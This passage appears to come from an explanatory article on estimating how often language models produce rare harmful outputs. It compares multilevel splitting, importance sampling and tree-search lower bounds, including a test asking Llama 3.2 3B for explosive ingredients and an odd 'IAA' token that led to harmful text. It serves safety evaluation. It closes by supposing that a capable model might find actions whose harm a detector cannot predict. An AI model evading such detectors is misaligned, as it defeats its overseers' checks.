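Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the internal activity of the same three models. They fit a probability distribution to the activity just before the model makes its prediction, and started with 2,000 examples. They scored each example by how far the target token was ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. In each round they kept the top 40 per cent, copied them and varied the copies. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

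Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no inputs that produced them. In the earlier comparison, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates, which partly hid this problem. Testers working on a real failure couldn't make that adjustment, because they wouldn't know its true rate.

The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more. In repeated tests on ten combinations of model and text, the typical spread of its errors ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000. Rerunning it gave nearly the same answer, so averaging many runs would not help much.

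Most of the severe underestimates seem to have come from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu checked this with 12 target tokens in random hexadecimal strings, the hardest kind of text. With a normal distribution, which treats extreme activity as very rare, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their standard choice, which allows for more extreme activity, only one was. The estimates therefore depended heavily on an assumption about activity more extreme than most of the data used to fit the distribution.

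Which method is better also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, the pairing method did best because its estimates were usually too high. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the pairing method, which was also 300 to 400 times faster.

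Even the supposedly true rates used in the comparison are uncertain for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a typical error of nearly 50 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest tokens for this reason, splitting no longer did consistently better under the equal penalties. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees of safety, and haven't tested the method on larger models. They also mention a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues that can beat sampling by analysing a network directly, but only for untrained networks with random weights.

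### Bounds that don't depend on sampling luck

All the methods so far produce estimates that could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers. The method requires a single fixed prompt, access to the model's token probabilities and a program that decides whether an answer is harmful. It also requires that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever the model writes next.

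A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along the way. If a harmful answer begins with three tokens that have probabilities of 1, 10 and 50 per cent, the model will write that beginning 0.05 per cent of the time. The total chance of harm is therefore at least one in 2,000, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

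The tree is too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to guess which branches are most likely to become harmful, and explore those first. A poor guess wastes effort but can't make the bound false, because they add up only the probabilities of harmful branches they have found.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method to generate 1,000 tokens. At an ordinary randomness setting, sampling produced no harmful answers, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful answers ran from zero to 5.2 per cent. The tree search showed the rate was at least one in 2.4 million. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

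Together, these results still leave a range from one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The upper bound came from sampling alone, and the tree search did not lower it. In a similar experiment with Phi-4, the lower bound was only about two in 100 trillion at the same setting. At the least random setting, the search found no harmful answers from Phi-4, so the lower bound stayed at zero.

A positive lower bound proves that a model can fail, but a developer needs a low upper bound to show that failures are rare. Testers could get one from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of all the harmless answers they found and subtracting the total from 1. But a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways that this total would probably be too small for the bound to be useful.

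Even the lower bound depends on how accurately a program recognises harm. In the explosives experiments, the program looked for the names of three chemicals, so it would have counted a warning as harmful if it mentioned one of them, and missed dangerous instructions that used other names.

### What testers have to specify

With all these methods, testers estimate how often a specified output occurs on a specified set or distribution of inputs. The output might be a particular token or sentence, or anything an AI judge classifies as harmful. If the testers choose the wrong inputs, a precise estimate can still be a poor guide to what will happen in use, as the reworded request about xenophobia shows.

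Anthropic now knows about the package incident, so it could define a similar failure and estimate how often a model would cause it in a chosen set of exercises. But it could not have used any of these methods before the incident to find out what kind of exercise its tests lacked.

Testers can still discover unexpected routes to a failure they have already defined. Nazeri and colleagues found that, at some point in an answer, the meaningless-looking token "IAA" was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and that harmful text followed when the model wrote it. Ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed this. But their program could classify the text as harmful only because they had already specified which words to look for.

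A general catastrophe detector would reduce this limitation, since testers wouldn't have to list every kind of catastrophe in advance. It would still have to detect new kinds, and a capable model might find actions whose harm the detector couldn't predict.
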